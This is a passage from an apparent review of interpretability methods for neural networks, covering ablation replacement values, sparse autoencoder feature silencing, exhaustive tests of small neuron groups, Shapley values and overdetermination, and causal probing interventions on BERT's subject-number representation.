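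In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small weights on the loss moved the swapped activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. Grant and colleagues then tested a version of the loss that applies only to the directions under study, using artificial data with ten classes. Swaps trained with this loss alone had a distance of 0.007 from the natural activations, compared with 0.032 for the usual training. They produced the predicted answer in 99.9% of cases, compared with 99.7% for the usual training.

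The benefit was clearer when they trained the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across 30 training runs, differences in distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. But the runs used different losses, which could have contributed to this relationship in other ways.

The method needs labelled examples of the combination that a swap should produce, and these may not exist for unusual combinations. It also penalises harmless differences along with harmful ones. When the target is an average, that average may have the same fault as the midpoint in the small network. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that bringing activations closer to natural ones lowers the risk of activating a dormant pathway but doesn't remove it.

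### Repeating an experiment with another value

A simpler precaution when silencing components is to repeat the experiment with a different replacement value. Li and Subramani (2026) did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which studied circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models. They silenced each circuit by setting its components to zero and, as a random control, silenced the same number of other components of the same types.

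Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks usually mattered more than the random sets, but they weren't specific to their tasks. With one method of selecting circuits, silencing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than silencing another task's circuit did. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. For circuits made of individual neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

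Zero ablation could explain part of the larger components' low specificity, but probably not all of it. The circuits for different tasks shared many MLP blocks, and setting a whole block to zero also removes the constant part of its output. Later layers may need that part for every task, just as the unit in the first example needs an activation of at least 4 to keep the output at 0. Mean ablation preserves the constant part, and Li and Subramani report that their conclusions still hold when they use it.

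Even if setting a component to zero and setting it to its mean give the same result, that result can be wrong. If module 2 in the three-module example has a mean activation of zero, the two methods are identical, and both make the module look irrelevant.

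## Silencing features found by sparse autoencoders

A unit that responds to several unrelated things is often a poor target for silencing, even with a good replacement value. Researchers therefore often silence features that they find with a sparse autoencoder, which describes a layer's activations as combinations of a few features.

### One unit, several meanings

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, collected the 50 image patches that most strongly activated each unit in a late layer of ResNet-50 and grouped them by content. One unit's patches split almost evenly between column-like structures and foliage or textured backgrounds. Another unit in the same layer responded consistently to dog faces. If silencing the first unit lowers a class score, the cause could be the columns, the foliage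 or both.

A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has units by representing them as directions that can involve several units. For example, two units can hold three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Setting the first unit to zero erases the first feature and also distorts the other two. The features interfere when they occur together, but this causes little error if they rarely do. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) trained a small network to pass 32 such features through eight units. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well.

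### Subtracting one feature and nothing else

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. For the activations x of one cell or token, it computes

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here z is a list of coefficients, one for each feature, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus a constant. Training minimises

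reconstruction error + λ · average size of the coefficients

The second term pushes most coefficients to zero. Some designs instead keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients. The autoencoder is trained without feature labels, so researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

To silence features, a researcher encodes x, sets the chosen coefficients to zero and decodes the result. They then add back the reconstruction error, x − x̂, and run the rest of the network. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, use this procedure. For a single feature with coefficient zⱼ and direction dⱼ, the steps reduce to

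new activation = x − zⱼdⱼ

so the intervention subtracts that feature's contribution and leaves everything else in place.

If the researcher silences a feature without adding back the reconstruction error, the network also loses whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Suppose the activation x is (5, 3) and the autoencoder describes it as 4 · (1, 0) + 3 · (0, 1), which gives (4, 3). The later layers compute a score by doubling the first number and adding the second, so x scores 13. Silencing the second feature and adding back the error of (1, 0) gives (5, 0) and a score of 10, so the feature's effect is 3. If the researcher leaves out the error, the later layers receive (4, 0), the score is 8 and the effect appears to be 5. Even silencing an inactive feature would seem to lower the score by 2.

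Another solution is to compare the silenced reconstruction with the full reconstruction instead of with the original activation. In the example, this also gives 11 − 8 = 3. In a real network the two answers can differ, since the later layers may respond differently when their input is a reconstruction.

Adding back the error also has a drawback. If the autoencoder captured only part of a concept, the rest is in the error and still reaches the later layers when the feature is silenced. The measured effect is then the effect of the feature, which may understate the effect of the whole concept.

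### Eight features in an aircraft classifier

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, silenced features in a convolutional network that sorts photographs of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last feature map has 7 × 7 cells with 768 activations each, and the autoencoder described each cell using 8,192 features. Its reconstructions explained 99.8% of the variance in the activations.

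Sharma chose eight features with a recognisable theme, such as passenger windows or the struts between a biplane's wings. The features' names are approximate, and one named for the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 was sometimes active on engines. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 patches that activated it most and compared silencing the feature with blurring the matching part of the photograph. Sharma compared the scores after silencing with those for the full reconstruction, and used a random feature or a random region of the same photograph as controls.

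| Intervention | Fall in the correct class's score | Fall in the control | Predictions changed | Changed in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence the feature in its most active cell | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Silence the feature in all 49 cells | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Blur the matching patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur a 3 × 3 block of patches around it | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% | 4.5% |

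Silencing a feature only in its most active cell could hardly have had a large effect, because the network averages the 49 cells immediately afterwards. Silencing it in all 49 had about 14 times the effect. If the last steps of the network are roughly linear, each feature must have been active in at least 14 cells on average, since no other cell contributes more than the most active one. Those cells cover a large part of the picture for a feature named after a landing gear or a row of windows.

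Sharma concludes that the classifier's evidence is distributed over many features and locations. The results are consistent with this, but the comparison between blurring and silencing is uneven. Blurring a 3 × 3 block damages everything visible in nearly a fifth of the picture, while silencing removes one feature out of 8,192. A fair comparison would require silencing all the features that the blur changes. Sharma also picked the features partly because they were easy to interpret, so other features may influence the predictions more.

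The random control for silencing is also weak. Most features are inactive in any given cell, and subtracting a contribution of zero changes nothing. Silencing random features would therefore appear harmless even if every active feature mattered. A better control would be to silence other features that are active in the same photographs.

### Sets of features that change the answer

Silencing a small set of features can lower a classifier's accuracy. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) applied DINOv2, an image transformer, to short videos of people handling objects. They trained an autoencoder with 6,144 features on its activations, then trained a linear classifier on these features to identify which of 174 actions each video showed. The classifier was right 19.1% of the time. Zeroing the 50 features with the largest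 weights in the classifier lowered its accuracy to 16.3%, while zeroing 50 random features left it almost unchanged at 19.2%.

Dokme and Vishwanath got a larger effect with an autoencoder trained to keep the same features active from one frame to the next. Silencing only ten of its features lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while silencing ten random features again did not lower it. For each type of autoencoder, they reported the version most sensitive to silencing, so the typical drop is probably smaller than 9.3 points.

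Silencing more features didn't always lower accuracy further. With the first autoencoder, accuracy was higher after the researchers silenced 100 features (17.4%) than after they silenced 50. Some features count as evidence for an action and others as evidence against it, so the effects of silencing both kinds can partly cancel out.

These results show little about DINOv2 itself, because the researchers silenced the features only in the input to their own classifier and never decoded them back into the transformer. A linear classifier necessarily depends on features that have large weights and are active often enough. The experiment measures only how concentrated that dependence is, not whether a network uses the features.

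Hoang and colleagues decoded the features back into the language model Gemma-2-2B and used a stricter control. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to sets of trigger words, and the model had to find a set of trigger words among distractors and answer with its label. The researchers selected nine features that were active in at least 90% of the examples, silenced them at the last token and added back the reconstruction error. On prompts that the model normally answered correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. They also silenced 20 other sets of nine features, matched to the originals for how often and how strongly they were active. Average accuracy with these sets was 93.6%.

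The nine features as a set were therefore necessary for most of the correct answers. The size of the effect of silencing features also depends on the type of autoencoder. On a task that required copying a word from earlier in the prompt, silencing five features from one type left accuracy at 95.7%, while silencing five from another type lowered it to 65.1%.

Hoang and colleagues also silenced single features in many prompts and compared the resulting changes across all possible next words. Few features pushed the output in the same direction in every prompt. A feature can therefore affect predictions in many contexts without having one effect that a short label could describe.

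### Repeating the test with a second autoencoder

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights. A feature that seems to be part of the network may therefore be specific to one autoencoder's training run. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this with DINOv2 and SigLIP, another image transformer. For each setting, Li trained five autoencoders and paired every feature of one with a feature of another so that the paired features' directions matched as closely as possible overall.

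Li then subtracted a feature's contribution from every token, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the transformer's output. After doing the same with the matching feature, Li calculated

difference = Σ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ‖first change‖²

where the sums run over the images. A pair passes if the difference is at most 0.25. For instance, a matching feature that causes the same change at half the strength only just passes.

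| Where the autoencoders were trained | Features in each | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among the trained features. The agreement is therefore far better than chance, but in two of the three settings most pairs failed. Li also let a combination of several features replace the single match, in case the second autoencoder had split one feature into parts, but only a few more pairs passed.

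Similar directions are not enough because two features can point the same way and be active on different parts of an image. Li measures the disagreement at the layer itself as

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the similarity of the two features' patterns of activation across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With nearly identical directions (c = 0.98) and equal strengths (r = 1), the disagreement is 0.14 if ρ is 0.95 but 0.82 if ρ is 0.6. Predicting from this number which pairs would pass, with the same limit of 0.25, was wrong for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Researchers can therefore screen most pairs without running the later layers.

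An unimportant feature can pass the test, which compares the second effect with the size of the first, because two small effects can agree closely. Li measured changes in the transformers' output vectors and didn't test whether any prediction changed.

Bal found a more extreme mismatch: an autoencoder feature can have the right direction but never become active for the network feature it matches. In the small network with eight units, some pairs of features point in opposite directions along the same dimension, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Researchers often ignore the sign when comparing directions, so an autoencoder feature with the direction (1, 0) counts as a perfect match for both. But its ReLU turns negative inputs into zero, so it stays inactive when only the second feature is present. Silencing it then has no effect, whether or not the network uses that second feature.

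In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matched features never became active when they should have. In a poorer one, which often failed to include the right features among the few it activated, the number was 17. A researcher who finds no effect should therefore first check that the silenced feature was active.

### From the image to the feature

The claim that a classifier relies on landing gear requires that landing gear activates a feature and that this feature affects the prediction. Silencing the feature tests only the second causal link. If silencing a "landing gear" feature lowers the score for "Boeing 737", the feature affects that prediction, but it could still respond to something other than landing gear.

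Sharma's blurring provides some evidence about the first link. Blurring the 3 × 3 block lowered the feature's activation by 1.578 on average, compared with 0.286 for a random block. The same blur also lowered the class score. The block affects many other features too, and the small effect of silencing this one suggests that most of the fall in the score came through them.

In a transformer, the most active location may not contain the content that activates the feature, because attention moves information between patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, propose a method called CaFE to find that content. It works backwards from a feature's activation through the autoencoder and the transformer, scoring each image patch by its contribution. A feature they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor, but patches showing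 spilled pills elsewhere in the image had high scores. They report that the feature responds only when spilled pills appear with a frowning face.

These scores are calculations, so Han and colleagues checked them with an intervention. They started with a blank image, inserted the original patches in order of their scores, and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. It returned faster than when they inserted the patches where the feature had been most active. The test shows which patches are sufficient to activate a feature, though a mostly blank image is unlike the images the network was trained on. It doesn't show whether those patches are necessary when the rest of the image is present.

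Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. For some features, the most active patches were away from the content that drove the feature. Such features were rare in the early layers but made up about 14% in layer 22. A name based on the most active patches would probably be wrong for these features.

Gupta and Kumar tested the first link by swapping patches. For ten units that each responded to several things, they took an image, found the patch that activated the unit most and replaced it with another. Swapping in a patch from the same group, such as replacing one column with another, raised the activation by an average of 0.15 relative to the unit's usual range. A patch from the unit's other group lowered the activation, as did a patch chosen for an unrelated unit.

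The increase supports the idea that the unit responds to what the patches in a group have in common. The drop with the other group is harder to explain, because those patches were also among the 50 that activated the unit most. They may activate it only in their original surroundings, in which case the unit responds to a combination of patch and context. The visible edges of a pasted patch could also lower the activation. Gupta and Kumar used patch swapping to test single units, but the same test would work for sparse autoencoder features.

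### Features that respond to something missing

Even a correct name can be incomplete if a concept's absence also affects the feature. Hesse and colleagues define a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. This requires only a negative weight on the concept and some other source of activation. Suppose a unit computes

activation = ReLU(3 · setter fur − 4 · spaniel snout)

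The images that activate the unit most all show setter fur, and none shows a spaniel's snout. A researcher who looks only at these images will name the unit "setter fur" and miss half of what it does.

To look for such units in networks trained on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated each unit most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. In VGG-19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch from the images that activated the unit least. The pasted edges can't explain the drop to 0.94, because the random patches had similar edges.

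Silencing a unit can also miss the influence of a concept that keeps the unit inactive. In a photograph of a spaniel, the unit in the formula is already at zero, so silencing it changes nothing. Yet the snout affects the prediction by keeping the unit inactive. Editing the snout out of a photograph that also shows setter fur would raise the score for "setter". The same could happen with a sparse autoencoder's features, since its encoder can also have negative weights. Looking at the inputs that activate a feature least, as well as most, can reveal such concepts, and inserting these concepts into other images tests whether they suppress the feature.

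## Swapping and silencing the same twelve neurons

Researchers train sparse autoencoders largely because they expect single neurons to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed that expectation in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In one demonstration, removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King*. This led Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, to ask how many neurons in such a group are necessary, and whether other neurons could have the same effect. Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, few enough to test every subset.

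### The essay and its 18 neurons

The blogger thezvi quotes the essay at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata estimates about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. A pole is apparently the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's one concept gradually broadens. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

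According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata also re-examined GPT-2 XL, in which he had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in 2023. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that a neuron could make sense by itself but do something else in combination with others. He also thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

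These estimates are about what activates a neuron, whereas the *Lion King* demonstration tests how neurons affect the output. As Yavuz describes it, Qwen3-32B answered the riddle with "Scar", the villain. After Cammarata removed 18 neurons that seemed to be involved, it answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. This control shows that the effect depends on which neurons are removed, but not whether removing four of the 18 would have been enough. Yavuz adds that the essay doesn't explain how Cammarata chose the number of neurons or what he replaced their activations with.

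### Copying an activation from another question

Yavuz tested some groups by silencing them and others by activation patching, which copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives an example. A language model should prefer "is" to "are" after "The manager", and "are" to "is" after "The managers". A researcher records a neuron's activation on the plural input, copies it into the run on the singular input and measures how far the preference moves towards "are".

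The idea behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Mueller cites Vig and colleagues (2020) and Meng and colleagues (2022) as examples of its use in language models. Some researchers call patching an interchange intervention, especially when testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

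### Choosing twelve neurons

In this experiment, a neuron is one activation inside an MLP block, and Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The measurements are

margin = logit of the correct answer − logit of the alternative

relative effect = (original margin − margin after the intervention) / original margin

If an intervention lowers the margin from 4 to −2, the relative effect is 6/4, or 1.5. Any value above 1 means the model now prefers the alternative.

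To find promising neurons, Yavuz first estimated each one's effect from the slope of the margin with respect to its activation. If a neuron's activation is 2 and the margin rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation, setting the neuron to zero should lower the margin by about 0.6. For patching, Yavuz multiplied the same slope by the difference between the two activations. Yavuz then measured the actual effects of single neurons, either for all the neurons in two layers or for the 300 with the largest estimates. The final group is the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect, so a neuron with a weak effect by itself can still be included.

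Yavuz measured the effect of each of the 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, including the empty one. As a control, Yavuz applied the same intervention to 12 random neurons, with the same number in each layer.

### A group that passed the random control

The first study used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and ten questions about capital cities with two possible answers, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz chose the neurons by the effect of setting them to zero, then tried other replacement values in the same neurons:

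| Replacement | Median fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Values from another question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Mean over other capital questions | 0% |
| Zero, in 12 random neurons instead | 0% |

The first result looks convincing by the usual standards. The chosen neurons mattered much more than random ones, and setting them to zero also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. The same neuron had the largest effect on every question, even after Yavuz switched the positions of the two answers.

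Yet replacing their activations with those from another question had almost no effect. The activations hardly vary between questions. Their typical size is 2.53, and they typically differ from their mean over the other questions by only 0.12. Zeroing removes a nearly constant signal that later layers depend on, and a constant signal has the same effect on every question. The neurons may still carry something that all these questions share, such as the two-option format, but nothing in the results suggests that they carry information about Paris.

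The random control can't detect this problem because most randomly chosen neurons don't supply a signal that later layers depend on. To detect it, a researcher has to replace the activations with those from other questions of the same kind.

### From Scar to Simba

For the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 questions that each require two steps. "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires the model to identify the main character, Simba, and then his father's killer, Scar. Yavuz calls the intermediate answer, here "Simba", the bridge. A question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands has the bridge "France" and the answer "Paris".

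Earlier work suggested that a few neurons could affect such steps. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. According to Yavuz, they also found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps in questions that go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital.

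Yavuz tested three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. They answered almost all the individual steps correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. Their typical mistake was to answer with the bridge, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. The experiment used only questions that a model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1.

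For each question, Yavuz copied 12 activations from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the run on the combined question. The table gives the results, with the bridge as the alternative answer:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by patching all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Generated answer then begins with the bridge | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
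| Questions flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset: median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median relative effect on the group's own question | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Median relative effect on other questions | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

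An answer that begins with the bridge can still contain the right one. When asked for the country of the city where the Beatles formed, the patched Qwen model answered "Liverpool, England".

Unlike the neurons in the first study, these groups were fairly specific to their questions. The ranking of the subsets by effect hardly changed across other wordings of the same question, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. The same neurons had little effect on different questions, even when Yavuz copied their activations from the first step of the new question.

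Yavuz also chose a separate group of 12 neurons for each question, based on the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing these neurons mainly weakened the correct answer, lowering its logit by a median of 5.4 and raising the bridge's by 2.7. Patching the first group lowered the correct answer's logit by 3.7 and raised the bridge's by 4.1. In Qwen, zeroing sometimes produced neither the correct answer nor the bridge. When asked for the birth country of the painter of the *Mona Lisa*, the model answered "France" after zeroing but started writing about Leonardo da Vinci after patching. This is consistent with zeroing removing information and patching inserting it, although the two groups also contain different neurons.

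Patching has some effect even without the right bridge. When Yavuz copied activations from a different combined question, the median relative effect was between 0.85 and 0.92, about half the effect with the matching source. Part of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the original answer.

The rest doesn't prove that the model had worked out "Simba" on the way to "Scar". At the last token of the first-step question, the model is about to say "Simba", so the copied activations may promote that word as an output even if the neurons play no part in the intermediate step of the combined question. One could test for this by copying the activations from the first step of the Eiffel Tower question into the *Lion King* question and seeing whether the model answers "France".

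### How many of the twelve it takes

Flipping an answer never required all 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. A single neuron was enough for 8 of the 28 flipped questions across the three models.

In 17 of the 28 cases, Yavuz found two subsets with no neuron in common that each flipped the answer. The choice of neurons may still matter. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen, Yavuz checked the generated text for four flipping subsets of four neurons each, and all four included the same two neurons. Yavuz didn't check the text produced by the subsets with no neuron in common, so the evidence that they flip the answer comes only from the margin.

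Such separate subsets were much more common when the model was less confident, occurring in 13 of the 15 cases with an original margin below 4 but only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz picked this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact contrast is unreliable, but we should expect the same pattern from simple arithmetic. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1, whatever the original margin. If the original margin is 2.5, any three neurons flip the answer, so the 12 can be divided into four separate groups that each flip it. If the margin is 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, so any two groups that flip it must share at least two.

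### What a Shapley value hides

If two separate subsets of neurons can each flip an answer, they may be backups for each other, or their effects may simply add up. To tell which, a researcher has to compare the effect of changing both subsets with the effect of changing each one alone. Suppose a score s depends on two units, a and b, both with an activation of 1. If s = max(a, b), either unit is enough to keep the score at 1, so silencing one by setting it to zero changes nothing, while silencing both lowers the score by 1. If s = min(a, b), the score needs both units, so silencing either one already lowers it by 1.

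Yavuz measures the interaction between two neurons i and j as

I = effect of changing both − effect of changing i − effect of changing j

The table also includes a score that averages the two units. The effects are given as falls in the score:

| Score | Silence one unit | Silence both | Interaction I | Shapley value of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| (a + b)/2 | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
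| min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½ |

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a group's total effect among its members. They add the members one at a time in every possible order and average what each member contributes. For two units, the value of a is

½ · [s(a alone) − s(neither)] + ½ · [s(both) − s(b alone)]

This is ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = ½ for the maximum and ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = ½ for the minimum. In each sum, the first bracket is the effect of inserting a by itself, and the second is the effect of removing a while b remains. Each test gives different results for the maximum and the minimum, but the average of the two tests is the same. Silencing one unit would therefore disable the behaviour with the minimum but not with the maximum, even though the Shapley values are identical.

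In Yavuz's second study, the sum of the single-neuron effects, multiplied by a constant, explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. The constant was between 0.78 and 0.83, so changing a subset typically had somewhat less effect than the sum of its neurons' single effects. If the neurons were backups for each other, changing both would instead do more than the two single changes combined. Separate subsets can therefore each flip the prediction mostly because many neurons have partial effects, and some combinations of these are large enough to cross a threshold, with little sign of backups.

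Only 22 of the 2,112 pairs of neurons showed an interaction above the detection limit. But that limit was at least three times the numerical noise, which reached 0.5 logits in some runs, where an interaction of 1 logit could go unnoticed. An interaction of that size would matter for a question with a margin of 2 logits.

### Causes that single tests miss

Mueller argues that testing components one at a time will systematically miss some causes. The argument starts with an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so taking away just one makes no difference. If a cause has to make a difference by itself, neither rock broke the bottle. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes that are each sufficient to produce it.

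The maximum of a and b has the same structure. In Mueller's version for neural networks, two neurons both activate a third, whose activation levels off once either is active. Silencing just one changes very little, so a search that tests single neurons would discard both. Two neurons may also appear interchangeable only because the test data are narrow. If one responds to geography and the other to politics, both may raise the probability of country names, and a wider range of inputs would show the difference.

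In pre-emption, a slightly different case, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had missed. Suppose unit a in a network contributes 1 to a score, while unit b contributes 0 when a is active and 0.7 when a is silent. Silencing a lowers the score by only 0.3, silencing b changes nothing, and silencing both lowers it by 1. A researcher would see b's effect only after silencing a. If b compensated completely, a would appear irrelevant too.

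Language models contain backups of this kind. Mueller cites two examples. Backup heads are attention heads that take over when a researcher silences the heads that normally perform a task. In the Hydra effect, which McGrath and colleagues described, later layers partly compensate for a silenced layer.

The evidence for simultaneous overdetermination was weaker. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, and that causes in neural networks usually add up, so each has a measurable effect by itself. The nearly additive effects in Yavuz's groups are consistent with this.

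Mueller still considers it unacceptable to miss a few causes. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single tests will miss those kinds more often, which biases the overall findings. Measuring effects on a continuous scale doesn't solve the problem, because researchers usually keep only the components whose effects exceed a threshold, which excludes redundant components with small effects.

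### Joint tests and their costs

One remedy is to silence components together. Mueller suggests choosing them with a greedy search, citing an example by Vig and colleagues. Retesting the remaining components after each removal can reveal backups, as in Zhou and colleagues' separate work on image classifiers. Greedy searches are less reliable for overdetermination. For max(a, b), silencing either unit alone has no effect, so the first step gives no basis for picking either one over an irrelevant unit.

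Mueller also recommends insertion tests, which activate a component on inputs where it is normally inactive. A component then counts as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or inserting it produces the behaviour. Insertion tests would identify both units of max(a, b), which acts as an OR circuit, but the inserted activations may be off-distribution.

Testing every subset avoids these gaps within a group, but the number of subsets doubles with every added neuron. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, Goodfire's 18 have 262,144, and 40 have over a trillion. Even testing only pairs is impractical across a whole model. Li and Subramani studied models with at least 229,376 neurons, which form about 26 billion pairs.

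Researchers therefore have to choose a small group first, usually by testing or estimating each neuron's effect on its own. Yavuz acknowledges that this favours neurons that matter individually and can miss those that matter only in combination. A fully redundant pair would probably never enter the group of 12. The exhaustive test can show that the whole group isn't necessary, but it can't rule out other sets of neurons elsewhere in the model that flip the prediction.

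Different selection methods can pick very different neurons. Li and Subramani used two common methods of estimating effects to select neurons for the same tasks. The average overlap, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, was only 0.16. Two sets of 12 neurons with three in common would score about the same (3/21, or 0.14).

The selected neurons also varied between examples of the same task. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons selected for one example were also selected for at least half of the others. Silencing these few recurring neurons still clearly damaged performance on most tasks. This variation fits Yavuz's finding that a group of neurons chosen for one question had little effect on others, even though all the questions had the same two-step form.

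## Removing a property or replacing it inside a language model

Yavuz zeroed one group of neurons and patched another, so comparing the results can't show how much removing information differs from replacing it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) compared the two more closely by using a single property, the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. They either removed it from a language model's activations or replaced it with its opposite, and measured how fully each method changed it and how much the method disturbed another property.

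### A verb that has to agree with its subject

They first ran the comparison on BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb has to be singular because "boy" is singular. The plural noun "keys", just before the gap, should not affect the verb. A good intervention on the subject's number should therefore leave BERT's representation of "keys" unchanged. Before any intervention, BERT gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in 98.62% of the test sentences.

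The test set had about 305,000 sentences, but 83% of them had no distracting noun, so only the other 17% could reveal side effects. In that 17%, plural subjects occurred with a plural distracting noun about twice as often as singular subjects did. Canby and colleagues deliberately left such correlations in the data they used to learn the interventions, because researchers can't always remove them in practice.

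### Deleting a direction, crossing a boundary and following a gradient

All six methods in the comparison change BERT's activations and leave its weights alone. INLP, short for iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe to predict the subject's number and deletes the direction that the probe uses. If h is the activation and w is that direction, with length 1, then

new activation = h − (w · h)w

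INLP trains a probe, deletes its direction, and repeats this on what is left a chosen number of times. RLACE searches for the directions whose deletion maximizes the error of the best linear probe trained on what is left.

AlterRep uses the directions that INLP finds. After deleting them, it adds a new contribution on the side of the boundary that stands for the opposite number:

new activation = (h with the directions deleted) ± α · Σ |w · h| w

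The sign selects singular or plural, the sum runs over the deleted directions, and α sets the strength. Suppose the activation is (3, 2) and the only deleted direction is (1, 0), where positive values mean "plural". INLP changes the activation to (0, 2). AlterRep changes it to (−3, 2) with α = 1, or to (−0.3, 2) with α = 0.1.

The other three methods use a probe with hidden layers, whose boundary between singular and plural can be curved. They follow its gradient to find a small change to the activations that makes the probe predict the opposite number, and they limit how much each coordinate can change. Adversarial perturbations of images are found in the same way. FGSM takes a single step, PGD takes 40 smaller ones, and AutoAttack combines several attacks. Like AlterRep, these methods replace the property, whereas INLP and RLACE remove it.

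### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

To score the methods, Canby and colleagues trained further probes as judges. On unaltered activations, one judge identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and another identified the distracting noun's number with 88.4% accuracy. The scores compare the judges' probabilities before and after an intervention:

completeness C = 1 − distance between the subject judge's probabilities and the target

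selectivity S = 1 − distance between the noun judge's probabilities before and after

reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

The distances are scaled so that the largest possible value is 1. The target is a probability of 100% for the opposite number when a method replaces the property, and 50% for each number when a method removes it.

Suppose a singular subject starts with a 0% probability of being plural, and the distracting noun starts with 100%. A replacement raises the subject's probability to 90% and lowers the distracting noun's to 70%, so C = 0.9, S = 0.7 and reliability is 1.26/1.6, or 0.79. A removal with the same side effect raises the subject's probability only to 20%. That is 30 points short of the 50% target, out of a possible 50, so C = 0.4 and reliability is 0.51.

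Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low whenever either score is low. An intervention that changes nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of zero, so its reliability is zero too.

### Results by method and layer

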